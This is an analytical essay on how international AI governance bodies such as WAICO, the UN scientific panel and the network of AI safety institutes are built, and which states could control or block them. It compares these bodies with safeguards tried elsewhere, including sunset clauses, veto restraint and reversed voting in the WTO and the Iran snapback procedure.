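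Researchers disagree about why approval works. Dustin Tingley and Michael Tomz, in *How Does the UN Security Council Influence Public Opinion?* (2012), argue that an authorisation can act as a public commitment. Once the Council has authorised a war, citizens may feel that their country ought to help, even if they have learned nothing new about the war's merits. Jonathan Chu's *Social Cues* (2025) proposes that people look for the approval of liberal democracies. If so, a body with diverse members should persuade the public no better than an alliance of democracies, which would be a problem for Thompson's theory.

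The answer would affect the design of an AI body. If Chu is right, a club of democracies could give the United States most of the public support it wanted at home, and China's membership would add little. Thompson's theory implies that the same club would persuade few people outside it. Surveys of Americans cannot settle this, since Thompson's argument is largely about foreign publics. Experiments in Japan by Atsushi Tago and Maki Ikeda, published in 2015, found that Council authorisation increased Japanese support for American military action, but both theories would predict that result because Japan is a democratic ally of the United States. Experiments in countries such as Brazil, India or Indonesia would provide a better test.

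### From survey answers to decisions

What people say about a hypothetical war can differ from how they react to a real one. Shortly before the invasion of Iraq, the polling company MORI asked British adults whether they would support British participation. About three-quarters said yes if inspectors found proof of banned weapons and the UN voted for action, but only about a quarter did if neither happened. Britain went to war without either, and within days YouGov, another pollster, found that a small majority thought it was right to do so. Many people evidently rallied behind troops who were already fighting.

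The American evidence is similar. In Gallup's polls, President George H. W. Bush's approval rating rose from 64% to 82% when the Gulf War began in January 1991 with the Council's authorisation. His son's rose from 58% to 71% when the invasion of Iraq began in 2003 without it. The first gain was five points larger, which fits the finding that the Council's approval helps, but the younger Bush still gained 13 points without it. The political damage came later, as the occupation went badly and no weapons turned up, and by then nobody could separate the effect of the missing resolution from that of everything else that had gone wrong.

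Public opinion seems to matter most before a government acts, and when someone other than the leader has a vote on the decision. The British parliament voted on military action in Syria in 2013, whereas the American public learned of the raid on Venezuela only afterwards. Surveys of citizens are therefore more informative about countries whose leaders need permission to act, and about operations that governments cannot prepare in secret.

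Defying an AI body would differ from going to war in ways that could raise or lower public support. A forbidden training run sends no soldiers abroad and produces no pictures of casualties, so voters may not care that an international body objected, but they would also have no troops to rally behind. Much would depend on how the government explained its decision. An experiment that told respondents only that inspectors had refused permission would probably overstate how much support the government would lose by going ahead, because in practice the government would add that a rival country was about to build the same model. A more realistic experiment would vary both the inspectors' decision and the claim about the rival, to test whether the inspectors' decision still mattered to people who had heard that claim.

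## How the existing AI bodies are built, and who could control or block them

Governments have founded several organisations and forums that deal with AI, but none can forbid a training run. Their founding rules determine who makes appointments, who votes, who pays and who can block a decision, and these rules already favour some states over others.

### WAICO and its members

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). Brunei, Iran, Sudan, Togo and Vietnam signed on 31 July (Fudan University, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives*, 2026). A foreign ministry spokesman told reporters that there were 38 founding members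 by 9 November (曹 and 孙, Xinhua, 2026).

SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* lists 37 members as of August: 16 from Asia (counting Russia), 13 from Africa, five from Latin America and the Caribbean, and three from Europe (Belarus, Georgia and Serbia). They include Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and South Africa, but not the United States, India, Japan or any European Union country. Kazakhstan, Kenya and South Africa also signed the Finnish and Norwegian statement of September 2026, so some governments evidently see no conflict between joining WAICO and wanting an institution that could verify what AI developers do.

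Konstantinos Magliveras, a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, reviewed the WAICO agreement article by article. Its members are to match countries that need AI with those that can supply it, train people, encourage open-source software, and "align and coordinate" their strategies, rules and technical standards. Magliveras lists no power to inspect a laboratory or approve a model, and the agreement covers only civilian AI.

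WAICO's exclusion of military AI could become a loophole if governments ever gave the organisation stricter tasks. The same frontier model can write advertising copy and plan a cyberattack, so a government could remove a training run from WAICO's remit by calling it military.

### Counting the votes

WAICO has two organs, a Council in which every member has a seat and a Secretariat that carries out the Council's decisions. The Council needs at least two-thirds of the members present to meet. It tries to reach consensus, but if every effort fails, it can decide by two-thirds of the members "present and voting", and no member has a veto.

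A two-thirds quorum of the 29 members is 20. If only 20 members attend and all of them vote, a two-thirds majority is 14, so less than half of the membership can carry a decision.

| Members | Quorum | Votes needed if only a quorum attends | Votes needed if every member attends | Votes against that block if every member attends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 29 | 20 | 14 | 20 | 10 |
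| 38 | 26 | 18 | 26 | 13 |
| 100 | 67 | 45 | 67 | 34 |

All these figures assume that nobody abstains. Magliveras gives lower figures of 13 votes for an organisation with 29 members and one vote for an organisation with three. Both are too low if everyone at the meeting votes, since 13 out of 20 is 65% and one out of two is 50%. But abstentions normally do not count under this rule, and they did not count when the OPCW dismissed José Bustani. If one member abstains, both figures are therefore correct, since 13 out of 19 is 68% and one out of one is 100%.

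Abstentions can lower the number of votes needed much further. If 20 members attend and 11 abstain, a decision can pass by six votes to three, with the support of only a fifth of the membership. The Council could prevent this by setting a minimum number of votes in favour in its rules of procedure.

China cannot block a decision alone if three or more members vote, and it can pass one alone only in the unusual case where everyone else at the meeting abstains. In an organisation of 38, it would otherwise need the support of 17 other members at a meeting that just meets the quorum of 26, and 25 at a full meeting. The 13 African members on SESEC's list would be just enough to defeat a proposal at a full meeting. They could also block it by staying away, because the remaining 25 members would be one short of the quorum.

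On paper, then, WAICO is much harder for one state to control than the Board of Peace, whose chairman must approve every decision.

### The first members to ratify

The agreement takes effect after only three ratifications, and two states have approved it. China's legislature voted to ratify it on 6 November 2026, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). Russia's government accepted it later that month and instructed its foreign ministry to notify China, Vesti's *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ* reported. Klerk's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* gives 26 November as the date of both the Russian decree and the agreement's entry into force, so the date may apply only to Russia's acceptance.

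WAICO could already make decisions with three members. China and Russia would form a quorum without the third, and Magliveras warns that the organization might work as a bilateral arrangement. Its early decisions would matter more than most, because the agreement leaves the Council to settle the chairperson's powers, the scale of contributions and the financial regulations.

Later members might find these decisions hard to undo. Suppose two of three members adopt a rule of procedure and the organisation then grows to 38. If changing the rule takes the ordinary two-thirds majority, 26 members must vote for the change at a full meeting, so 13 can block it.

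China has a good reason not to use this advantage. It wants WAICO to look like the work of many countries, and rules written by China and Russia would make other governments hesitate to ratify. The simplest way to reassure them would be to postpone the main decisions until most signatories had joined.

### Money, staff and the host

WAICO's members are to pay annual contributions on a scale based on that of the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for mail. That scale has ten classes of country, plus one for the least developed. The Council may adjust each member's contribution for its wealth. WAICO can also earn money from projects and accept contributions from other governments, international organisations, companies and individuals. The Council must approve outside money, which must not distort the organisation's purposes.

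These conditions are sensible, but the Council also judges whether they have been met. A Chinese AI company could offer free models or computing time to all members, and a Council made up largely of countries that need both would find it hard to call the gift a distortion. Evidence on aid to elected members of the UN Security Council suggests that support for poor countries can cost a rich state little. WAICO's stated purpose is to provide the same benefits that might influence votes, so outsiders would struggle to tell vote-buying from its ordinary work.

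Much will depend on who runs the Secretariat. SESEC reports that its leadership was still unsettled in August and that most members have limited technological capabilities. China is the only member with companies near the frontier of AI, so staff who need an expert on testing large models will often have to borrow one from China. Randall Stone's work on the IMF suggests that such access to staff can matter more than votes.

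The headquarters are in Shanghai, so China will decide who gets a visa and whose equipment the offices run on. As host of the UN, the United States refused a visa to the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat in 1988, and the General Assembly moved a meeting from New York to Geneva to hear him. In 2025 the United States denied visas to the Palestinian president, Mahmoud Abbas, and his delegation, and Abbas addressed the Assembly by video. A host can make participation awkward for a government it dislikes, but visa refusals are public, and other members can respond. Secret access to the Secretariat's communications would be harder to detect, as UNSCOM's experience in Iraq suggests.

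### China's case for WAICO

China presents WAICO as an answer to exclusion. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) reports that President Xi Jinping promised to help poorer countries close the gap in AI and to prevent a "new historical injustice". Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that António Guterres attended the launch and said that a handful of countries or companies must not govern AI.

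The complaint is justified, since most countries in Africa and Latin America have no seat in the groups where rich countries discuss AI testing and chip supplies. In WAICO, Togo has the same vote as China, and any state may apply to join. UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico ahead of APEC summit* reports that in November China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, invited the United States to join. With 39 members in WAICO, the United States would need 13 partners to block a decision at a full meeting. China would also need 13 but would find them more easily.

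The worry is that WAICO's members would adopt Chinese standards voluntarily. A ministry that receives Chinese models, training and engineering advice will probably write rules that suit Chinese products. SESEC leaves open whether WAICO will lead to real pluralism or to standards led by China. Chatham House thinks China wants to set rules with the support of the Global South, and a Chinese official privately told its researcher that Beijing planned to greatly expand WAICO's membership.

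According to Magliveras, if WAICO wrote rules for AI, the UN might have to consult it as an organisation as well as hear each of its members. A position that China had worked out with its partners in Shanghai would then reach the UN as the view of dozens of states.

Other observers doubt that WAICO will do much. CEIAS, a Central European institute that studies Asia, sees it mostly as a way to group activities that China already runs with individual countries, such as training courses. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (2026), a comparison of fifteen AI institutions and agreements, treats it as the first organisation to anchor a second centre of AI governance, but adds that nobody can assess it by its conduct yet.

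WAICO does not count as captured so far, because China's founding role and influence are out in the open. It would come much closer to capture if China's share in its decisions became large but hard to see.

### The UN's scientific panel

The UN General Assembly's resolution 79/325 (2025) set out the terms for an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. A June draft of the resolution, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (2025), limited it to non-military AI, much like the military exclusion in WAICO's agreement.

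The panel has 40 members, who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. Guterres invited applications, received more than 2,600, and proposed a list to the Assembly. The rules allow no more than two people of the same nationality or with the same employer, so American universities and companies cannot fill the panel with their own researchers. The United States and China have two members each.

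In February 2026 the General Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate and said the UN should not dictate how countries govern AI. No state has a veto in the General Assembly, so the United States could not block the list alone, and the panel began work.

A panel chosen this way is hard to capture, but states can influence it indirectly. The Secretary-General proposes the names, and any permanent member of the Security Council can veto a candidate for Secretary-General. Guterres's term ends in December 2026, so the next list, due in about two years, will come from a successor whom both the United States and China were willing to accept. That person might avoid scientists whom either government strongly disliked. The panel also relies on UN staff, and the United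 States, which is responsible for 22% of the UN's regular budget, has often paid late or less than it owed.

The panel reviews existing research and writes one main report a year, which must be relevant to policy without recommending any. Its weakness is that it cannot make a company hand over a model, test results or an account of an accident. If OpenAI or a Chinese laboratory finds a dangerous ability in a model and tells nobody, the panel has no way of knowing. Companies, and the governments that regulate them, therefore have some influence over the panel's conclusions, because they can withhold information without ever contacting its members.

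Governments can more easily grant independence to a body with so little power. They approve the summaries of the IPCC, the UN's climate panel, line by line, and any of them can hold up a sentence. They do not approve the AI panel's report this way, but they might ask for a similar right if its findings started to trigger inspections or trade restrictions.

The Global Dialogue held its first session in July 2026. Governments, companies and researchers attend, and the two chairs write a summary. The participants adopt no binding decisions, so a state has nothing to veto. Magliveras concludes that neither UN body can produce binding law on AI. A government that disagrees with the discussion loses almost nothing by not attending.

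### The network of AI safety institutes

Government testers have better access to frontier models than the UN's scientists do. Britain and the United States announced AI safety institutes in November 2023, and other countries followed. An international network of these institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with the United States as chair. Its founding members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States.

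The members compare testing methods and sometimes run the same tests on the same model, which can show, for example, whether a safeguard that works in English fails in Swahili. They share no treaty, budget or inspectors. Each institute is an office of its own government and gets access to models through national law or agreements with companies. In August 2024, the American institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that let it test new models before and after release.

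A new government in Washington was therefore enough to change the network. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the executive order on AI that had guided the American institute's work. In June the Department of Commerce renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. The centre kept its testing role, but the department told it to guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology and to assess rival countries' AI systems as well.

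Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. That December, the network's members also dropped "safety" from its name, calling it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain took over as coordinator.

The United States did not need to win a vote, because the other members accepted a narrower, more technical programme to keep the country with the most important companies in the network. Some would defend the result, since measurement is the part of the work that sceptical governments can accept, and any later verification will need it. But if an election in one member country can change the network's purpose, the network has little protection against that country.

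China is outside the network. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes China's counterpart to the British and American institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association, as a coalition of existing institutions that mainly represents the country in international discussions. In June 2025 it did not appear to be set up to test frontier models independently, unlike those institutes. A joint test by American and Chinese officials would therefore have needed both political consent and a Chinese partner with the staff and authority to carry it out.

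### Consensus in the talks on autonomous weapons

Military AI falls outside both WAICO and the UN panel. Governments discuss one part of it, weapons that select and attack targets without further human action, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. This 1980 treaty restricts arms such as booby traps and blinding lasers. A group of government experts has met in Geneva since 2017 and works by consensus, so any state can block a proposal.

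The group's one notable success came in 2019, when it agreed on eleven non-binding guiding principles, including that humans remain responsible for decisions to use these weapons. At the convention's review conference in December 2021, many governments wanted to start negotiating a treaty, but Russia, India and the United States were opposed, and the conference agreed only to continue the discussion. When the experts met again in March 2022, shortly after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia objected to the agenda and the group had to start its work in informal sessions.

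With this kind of blocking, a government that dislikes a proposal can keep quiet while another objects, and no recorded vote will show how many governments shared the objection.

Supporters of a treaty have used votes in the General Assembly to show how many states agree with them. In December 2024 the Assembly voted 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, for a resolution that provided for new consultations in New York. Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against. A year later the United States voted against a similar resolution. The votes leave little doubt that most governments want rules, but an Assembly resolution cannot force any state to negotiate or give up a weapon.

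The experts' mandate was to draft elements of an agreement, again by consensus, without deciding whether it would be binding. They were to report to the convention's next review conference in November 2026, which also decides by consensus.

A serious argument for the consensus rule is that it keeps Russia, China and the United States in the talks, and anything they accept is more likely to change what their armies do. A treaty on autonomous weapons that all three rejected would bind mainly countries that are not leading the development of these weapons. The argument would be more convincing if the talks had brought the three powers closer to accepting limits. After nine years the group has produced principles and drafts, while armies have used increasingly autonomous drones in Ukraine.

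Countries that lose patience can negotiate elsewhere, as they did on anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. None of the three powers has joined either treaty. They could not veto an AI body founded this way, but they could stay out of it.

### Companies, chips and the power to act alone

None of these bodies can take much away from the United States or China. Both governments have stronger tools of their own, the most direct being their authority over the companies that build frontier models.

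In October 2023 President Joe Biden issued an executive order that used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, to make companies report training runs that used more than 10²⁶ computing operations, along with the results of their safety tests. Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. The American government was able to start and stop collecting the kind of information an AI inspectorate would need without consulting any other country. China requires companies to register generative AI services and pass a security assessment before offering them to the public, and its 2017 intelligence law obliges organisations to assist with state intelligence work. Either government could make its companies admit foreign inspectors or refuse them entry.

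Export controls give the United States power over companies in other countries. In October 2022 it restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. The rules also cover many chips made abroad. If a factory in Taiwan uses American software or machinery to make an advanced chip, American law can require a licence before anyone ships the chip to China, even if neither the seller nor the buyer is American.

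The US government has changed its rules on chip exports several times to suit its own aims. In May 2025 the Trump administration cancelled a plan that would have limited chip sales to most of the world. In December Trump agreed to let the US company Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China, with a quarter of the revenue going to the US government. Other governments had no vote on either decision, although both affected how quickly Chinese laboratories could train new models.

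An AI body would need the United States to carry out any penalty that cut off a state's chips. The body could use this penalty against China or a smaller country, but hardly against the United States itself. Members would know this when they negotiated, and China would have reason to see such a body as an extension of American export policy.

The United States depends on other countries for its control over advanced chips. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of those chips, South Korean companies supply much of the memory, and Japanese companies provide essential materials. The United States therefore spent months persuading the Netherlands and Japan to add export controls of their own, which both did in 2023.

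China also has leverage, because it processes most of the world's rare earths, metals used in magnets and chipmaking equipment. In October 2025 it announced export controls on them, some of which covered foreign products containing small amounts of Chinese material. After Trump and Xi met at the end of that month, China suspended the broadest of these controls for a year, and the United States suspended some measures against Chinese companies. The two governments reached this truce by threatening each other's supplies, without involving any international body.

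### Pax Silica

In December 2025 the United States began to organise its suppliers by launching Pax Silica, a group of countries that agree to cooperate on secure supplies of minerals, chips, energy and computing power. Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea were among the first to sign its declaration, and Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and India followed in early 2026.

UA.News, citing the South China Morning Post, describes WAICO as a competitor to Pax Silica. The two compete for partners but are built very differently. Pax Silica is based on a non-binding declaration and has no council that could outvote the United States. Its members benefit through contracts, investment and access to American technology, all of which Washington can offer or withhold country by country. WAICO gives its members less immediate value but a much clearer right to vote.

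Lloyd Gruber's account of states joining on someone else's terms fits Pax Silica fairly well, at least for a country that needs chips for its data centres. But Chinese companies publish many of their strongest models for anyone to download, so a government that falls out with Washington can still run a capable model if it has the chips.

Some of the countries that the United States needs could use their position to press it to join an international body. The Netherlands, Australia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates all signed the Finnish and Norwegian call for an international institution. The Dutch government could in principle cooperate on chip machines only if the United States joined such a body, which would make it harder for the United States to stay out. This would be a considerable risk for the Netherlands, because ASML's machines contain American parts and the country relies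 on American protection through NATO. No signatory has publicly set such a condition.

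## Safeguards tried or proposed in existing international bodies

Existing AI bodies have too little power to have tested many safeguards. Older organisations have had to deal with members that stretched mandates, blocked decisions or gained influence over staff and money, and the remedies they tried have often had discouraging results.

### Stretched mandates

Explicit wording is the obvious remedy for disputes like those over Iraq, which arose from gaps in the text, but a powerful state can refuse to accept it. In November 2002 the Security Council could have stated in resolution 1441 that no state may use force under it or any earlier resolution without a further vote. The United States would not have accepted that sentence, and without a resolution the inspectors would probably not have returned to Iraq. Byers, an international lawyer, defends deliberate ambiguity as a way to "preserve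 the rules for better days" when the Council faces a crisis it cannot control.

The British government was able to build its case for war on that ambiguity. Explicit wording forces members to have the argument before the vote, while the others can still withhold their support. A determined state can reject the text and act alone, but it cannot then claim that the body authorized its action.

A sunset clause ends a mandate on a set date unless members renew it. *Ending Security Council Resolutions* (Galbraith 2015) explains that such clauses matter especially in the UN Security Council because a permanent member can veto the repeal of an old resolution as well as the adoption of a new one. The lawyer David Caron called this power the "reverse veto". After the Gulf War, the United States used it to stop other members from relaxing the sanctions on Iraq, and the same power protected the 1990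 authorization to use force from repeal. Under a sunset clause, a state that wants to keep a mandate has to win a new vote.

The same rule can close a body without a decision to close it. The UN had kept a peacekeeping mission since 1991 in Western Sahara, a territory that Morocco claims. On 30 October 2026, a day before the mandate expired, Russia vetoed an American draft that would have backed Moroccan sovereignty and ended the mission the following April. A Russian draft to extend the mission for a year then failed, with three votes in favour, one against and eleven abstentions, according to Boston 25 News' *Rival US and Russia resolutions on disputed Western Sahara are defeated*. The mission began to shut down on 1 November, sooner than either draft had proposed. Morocco welcomed the result, according to *UN peacekeeping mission in Western Sahara ends after 35 years* (2026).

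Investigators are especially vulnerable to this. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN expert panel that had monitored sanctions on North Korea for 14 years. Britain has accused Russia of receiving North Korean missiles, according to The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran* (2026), so Russia had reason to fear what the panel might report.

An AI body would therefore do better to put end dates on penalties and leave inspections open-ended. Even then, a state with a temporary mandate could rush to finish before it expires, or continue on another legal basis, as the Board of Peace could under its own charter.

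Galbraith suggests a more flexible device, the "trigger termination", which lets someone other than the whole Council end a mandate early. The drafters have to choose who can start the termination, on what grounds, and how long the mandate then lasts. For example, any two permanent members might be able to end a mandate to use force sixty days after declaring that the states using it had gone beyond its purpose. Those states would have to listen to complaints during the campaign, though they might escalate the war to finish it within the sixty days.

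Reporting duties are easier to agree on and easier to satisfy with very little. The 1990 coalition only had to keep the Council informed, and the Board of Peace writes its own reports on Gaza. After NATO's war in Libya, Brazil proposed something more demanding. President Dilma Rousseff raised the idea in the General Assembly in September 2011, and in November Brazil's ambassador presented a paper on it, *Responsibility while protecting* (2011), to the Council, according to GPPi's *Brazil as a Norm Entrepeneur* (2013). The Brazilian paper's title adapts the phrase "responsibility to protect", the principle that other states should act through the Council when a government fails to protect its people from atrocities.

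In 2011, Brazil proposed that states using force under a UN Security Council mandate should exhaust peaceful means first, keep to the letter and spirit of the mandate, and do less harm than they prevented. It also wanted the Council to monitor how states interpreted and carried out its resolutions during a military campaign. Western governments feared that this would let opponents of a campaign obstruct it after failing to veto it. The Council never adopted such a procedure, and Brazil (2014) was still asking other governments to consider the idea.

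A monitoring committee might not have changed much in Libya, because its permanent members could have insisted on a veto over its conclusions and NATO knew far more than anyone else about what its aircraft had hit. The Igarapé Institute's *To Save Succeeding Generations* (2015) suggests the International Court of Justice or an ombudsperson as possible outside reviewers. They would not be subject to a veto, but they would still need evidence from the states they were reviewing.

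In response to the Board of Peace, JURIST argues that the Security Council's ten elected members should refuse to support similar bodies unless the authorising resolution requires annual financial disclosure, open appointment of the leadership, and an end date after which full Council oversight returns. Seven elected members can defeat a resolution by abstaining, even if all five permanent members vote for it. Five would have been enough in the vote on Gaza, because China and Russia abstained.

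Resolution 2803 already had an end date, so only the other two conditions would add anything. Holding the group together would be difficult because each elected member serves only two years, may want American aid, and would have to explain why it was delaying a mission that might save lives. Members could make refusal easier by adopting the conditions before any particular crisis. A state could still meet the wording of the conditions but not their purpose, for instance by publishing accounts that show totals but not who received the money.

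### Deadlock in the Council

Abolishing the veto would require amending the UN Charter, and all five permanent members would have to ratify the amendment. Governments have therefore looked for ways to work around the veto.

The oldest of these safeguards is a 1950 resolution known as Uniting for Peace, which lets the UN General Assembly take up a crisis when disagreement among the permanent members has stopped the Security Council from acting. Either nine Council members, with no veto, or a majority of UN members can call an emergency session, which may meet within 24 hours. The Assembly can then recommend measures, including the use of force. United Nations University's *Uniting for Peace* (2024) lists eleven emergency sessions.

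When Britain, France and Israel attacked Egypt over the Suez Canal in the autumn of 1956, the UN General Assembly called for their withdrawal and sent the first UN peacekeeping force. Britain and France, which both had vetoes in the Security Council, left Egypt before the end of the year. That same autumn, the Assembly passed five resolutions on the Soviet intervention in Hungary, but Soviet troops stayed. The main difference was that the Assembly needed a powerful state to enforce its demands, and the United States put heavy financial pressure on Britain, while no state was prepared to coerce the Soviet Union.

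The UN General Assembly's recommendations are not binding, and its peacekeepers need the host country's consent. However, Gaston (2026) explains in *General Assembly Engagement on Peace and Security in the 80th Session* that the Assembly can set up its own bodies, such as commissions of inquiry. It could create one to study AI accidents, and no state could veto the decision, but the investigators could enter a laboratory only if the host government agreed.

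States often do not use these powers. Nobody called an emergency session over NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia in 1999 or the invasion of Iraq in 2003. Gaston lists the American raid on Venezuela among the crises the Assembly did not take up in 2025–26.

Since April 2022 the UN General Assembly has had to debate every Security Council veto within ten working days, unless it is discussing the matter in an emergency session. Liechtenstein led the initiative, and Britain, France and the United States co-sponsored it two months after Russia invaded Ukraine. A permanent member does not have to defend its veto, but every member that cast one through 2025 chose to speak in the debate, according to Security Council Report's *Living with the Veto* (2026).

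By the end of August 2026 there had been twenty vetoes and fourteen of these debates. United Nations University's *The Veto Initiative* (2024) records in its updated count that the Assembly adopted no resolution in any of them. Vetoes did not become rarer either. Permanent members blocked seven drafts in 2024, the most since 1986. That does not prove the rule useless, because the wars in Gaza and Ukraine gave these members more to disagree about, and nobody can count the vetoes that embarrassment prevented. At a debate in October 2026 on a Chinese and Russian veto over Iran, the Assembly's president, Khalilur Rahman, said that the rule "cannot substitute for effective Security Council action" (Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026)). The rule also does not cover drafts that sponsors withdraw because they expect a veto.

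Some governments have asked the permanent members of the UN Security Council to limit their use of the veto voluntarily. In 2015 France and Mexico proposed that the five should not use it in cases of mass atrocity, and 107 states have signed up. A second pledge from the same year, open to all members of the Council, has the support of 130 states. France is the only permanent member to support the first pledge, and only France and Britain support the second. Neither country has cast a veto since December 1989, so the pledges have not won over any permanent member that still uses it. Even if all five joined, the pledges would rarely apply to a veto of AI inspections, because few inspections would concern an atrocity.

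Article 27(3) of the UN Charter, a neglected rule, might be more useful. It requires a Security Council member that is party to a dispute to abstain from decisions about settling it peacefully. Security Council Report's *In Hindsight* (2026) notes that many governments have called for the rule's revival since Russia vetoed resolutions on its own war. The rule does not apply to binding measures under Chapter VII, and members can argue over what counts as a "dispute". Several states circulated a draft resolution encouraging its use, but by September 2026, according to Gaston, they had not put it forward. The founders of an AI body could write a clearer rule that bars members from voting on inspections of their own laboratories, though a member could still ask an ally to vote in its place.

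### Reversed voting

All these methods leave the veto in place but are meant to make it more awkward to use. Under reversed voting, a measure takes effect unless members vote to stop it, so a state that wants to block it needs enough support to win a vote.

Under the agreement that preceded the WTO, a ruling in a trade dispute needed the consent of every member, including the government that had lost. Since 1995, WTO members have adopted rulings by "negative consensus", meaning that a ruling becomes binding unless every member agrees to reject it. The winner would have to agree to the rejection, so adoption is practically automatic. USTR's *U.S. Statements at the April 21, 2026, DSB Meeting* (2026) restates the one exception, which is that members do not adopt a ruling if one of the parties appeals first.

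Appeals in WTO disputes go to the Appellate Body, which has seven seats and needs three judges for each case. Members appoint the judges by ordinary consensus, so any government can block an appointment, and the United States has blocked appointments since 2017. By 11 December 2019 too few judges remained to hear a new appeal, and the WTO has not guaranteed a binding two-stage process since, according to EEAS's *EU Statements Made at the Regular Dispute Settlement Body Meeting* (2026). A government that loses a case can now keep the ruling from becoming binding by appealing it, because the Appellate Body has no judges to hear the case.

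The United States has used this loophole itself, appealing to the empty court against a ruling on American tax credits (Kanth, 2026, *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional*). The WTO took the ruling off its agenda, and China objected (SUFE, *Panel to review Indian measures on batteries, e-vehicles*). On 24 February 2026, the United States blocked, for the 95th time, a proposal from 130 members to begin filling the vacancies. It refused for the 98th time on 23 June (Kanth, 2026, *US again extends Appellate Body paralysis amid DSS reform talks*).

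American officials argue that the judges went beyond what governments agreed to in trade negotiations, for example in a case about cotton subsidies (RFD News' *WTO Appeals Paralysis Weakens Global Agricultural Trade Enforcement*). Howse's *Unappealable but not Unappealing* points out that the Biden administration did not lift the block either, so the grievance is not one president's alone. Reversed voting may have made the quarrel worse. Members could hardly ever reject a ruling they thought mistaken, so an unhappy government could intervene only in the choice of judges. The European Union, China and others have set up a substitute for appeals among themselves, but it does not bind the United States.

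The Security Council used reversed voting in resolution 2231, which it adopted in July 2015 to put the Iran nuclear deal into effect. Western governments were willing to lift UN sanctions but feared that Russia or China would veto their return if Iran cheated. The negotiators solved this with a procedure known as snapback:

1. A state that takes part in the deal notifies the Council of what it "believes" is significant non-performance.
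2. The Council has thirty days to adopt a resolution that keeps the sanctions lifted.
3. If it does not, six earlier sanctions resolutions apply again.

In the second step, members vote on whether to keep the sanctions lifted, so a veto helps to bring them back. Britain alone could have restored the sanctions even if the other fourteen members had voted to keep them lifted. This power was due to expire on 18 October 2025.

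In August 2020, two years after leaving the Iran nuclear deal, the Trump administration tried to use the deal's snapback mechanism to restore UN sanctions on Iran, arguing that Security Council Resolution 2231 still named the United States as a participant. Thirteen of the other fourteen Council members rejected that reading and disregarded the attempt.

On 28 August 2025 Britain, France and Germany sent a notification of their own. Britain's ambassador cited Iran's "clear and deliberate non-compliance", according to Iran International (2025). On 19 September the Council voted on a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted, and only Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia supported it. A week later China and Russia proposed a six-month extension of the deal. Nine members voted against that draft, four voted for it and two abstained (Scoop, *UN Security Council Blocks China-Russia Resolution On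 Iran Sanctions*, 2025). The sanctions returned the next day.

According to Security Council Report (2025), China and Russia argued that the Europeans had lost the right to use the procedure by breaking their own commitments and reimposing national sanctions. Russia's Permanent Mission to the UN said the notification had no legal force. The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2025) reported another objection, that the Europeans had skipped the deal's own dispute procedure, which takes up to 35 days. The Europeans replied that they had begun the dispute procedure in January 2020 and that it had failed.

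The Europeans had the stronger case on the wording. The resolution requires only that a participant believe there is significant non-performance, and Iran had enriched uranium far beyond the deal's limits. The complaint about fairness has more merit, because Iran began to exceed those limits only after the United States had left the deal and restored its own sanctions.

Winning the procedure did not end the dispute over the sanctions. According to Tehran Times' *End of the ‘unipolar order’*, China's ambassador maintains that resolution 2231 expired in October 2025 and that the Council has finished with the subject. The committee that should supervise the sanctions has no chair because Council members have not agreed on one. Diplomats told The National that China and Russia had rejected all eight experts UN staff proposed for the committee's panel. On 17 September 2026 the two countries vetoed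 an American draft to extend the panel's mandate, although eleven members supported the draft. Britain insists that the sanctions bind every state, but the UN has no working body to report violations.

Both cases failed because reversed voting applied to the main decision but not to the appointments it depended on.

| Decision | If members cannot agree | Who gains from deadlock |
|---|---|---|
| Ending a mandate that has no end date | The mandate continues | The state using it |
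| Renewing a mandate with a sunset clause | The mandate ends | Any state that wants it gone |
| Rejecting a WTO ruling | The ruling becomes binding | The government that won |
| Appointing WTO judges | The seats stay empty | A government that expects to lose |
| Keeping Iran's sanctions lifted | The sanctions return | The states that wanted them back |
| Choosing a chair for the sanctions committee | The committee does no work | Iran and its partners |

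An AI inspectorate with reversed voting would also need a default for each supporting decision. Inspectors could stay until members chose successors, and last year's budget could continue until members adopted a new one. The founders would also have to decide who could start the process. If any state could, as with snapback, the leading power could impose penalties on a rival almost at will. Requiring a finding by the inspectors first would reduce that danger, but it would also give states more reason to try to control the inspectors.

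### Staff, money and courts

José Bustani's removal from the OPCW showed that a fixed term gives little protection to an official whom members can dismiss by vote. A stronger rule would allow dismissal only for serious misconduct, after a hearing by an independent panel, and keep the official in post until a tribunal had ruled. It would also require votes for dismissal from a set share of all members, rather than of those voting, so that abstentions would not make dismissal easier.

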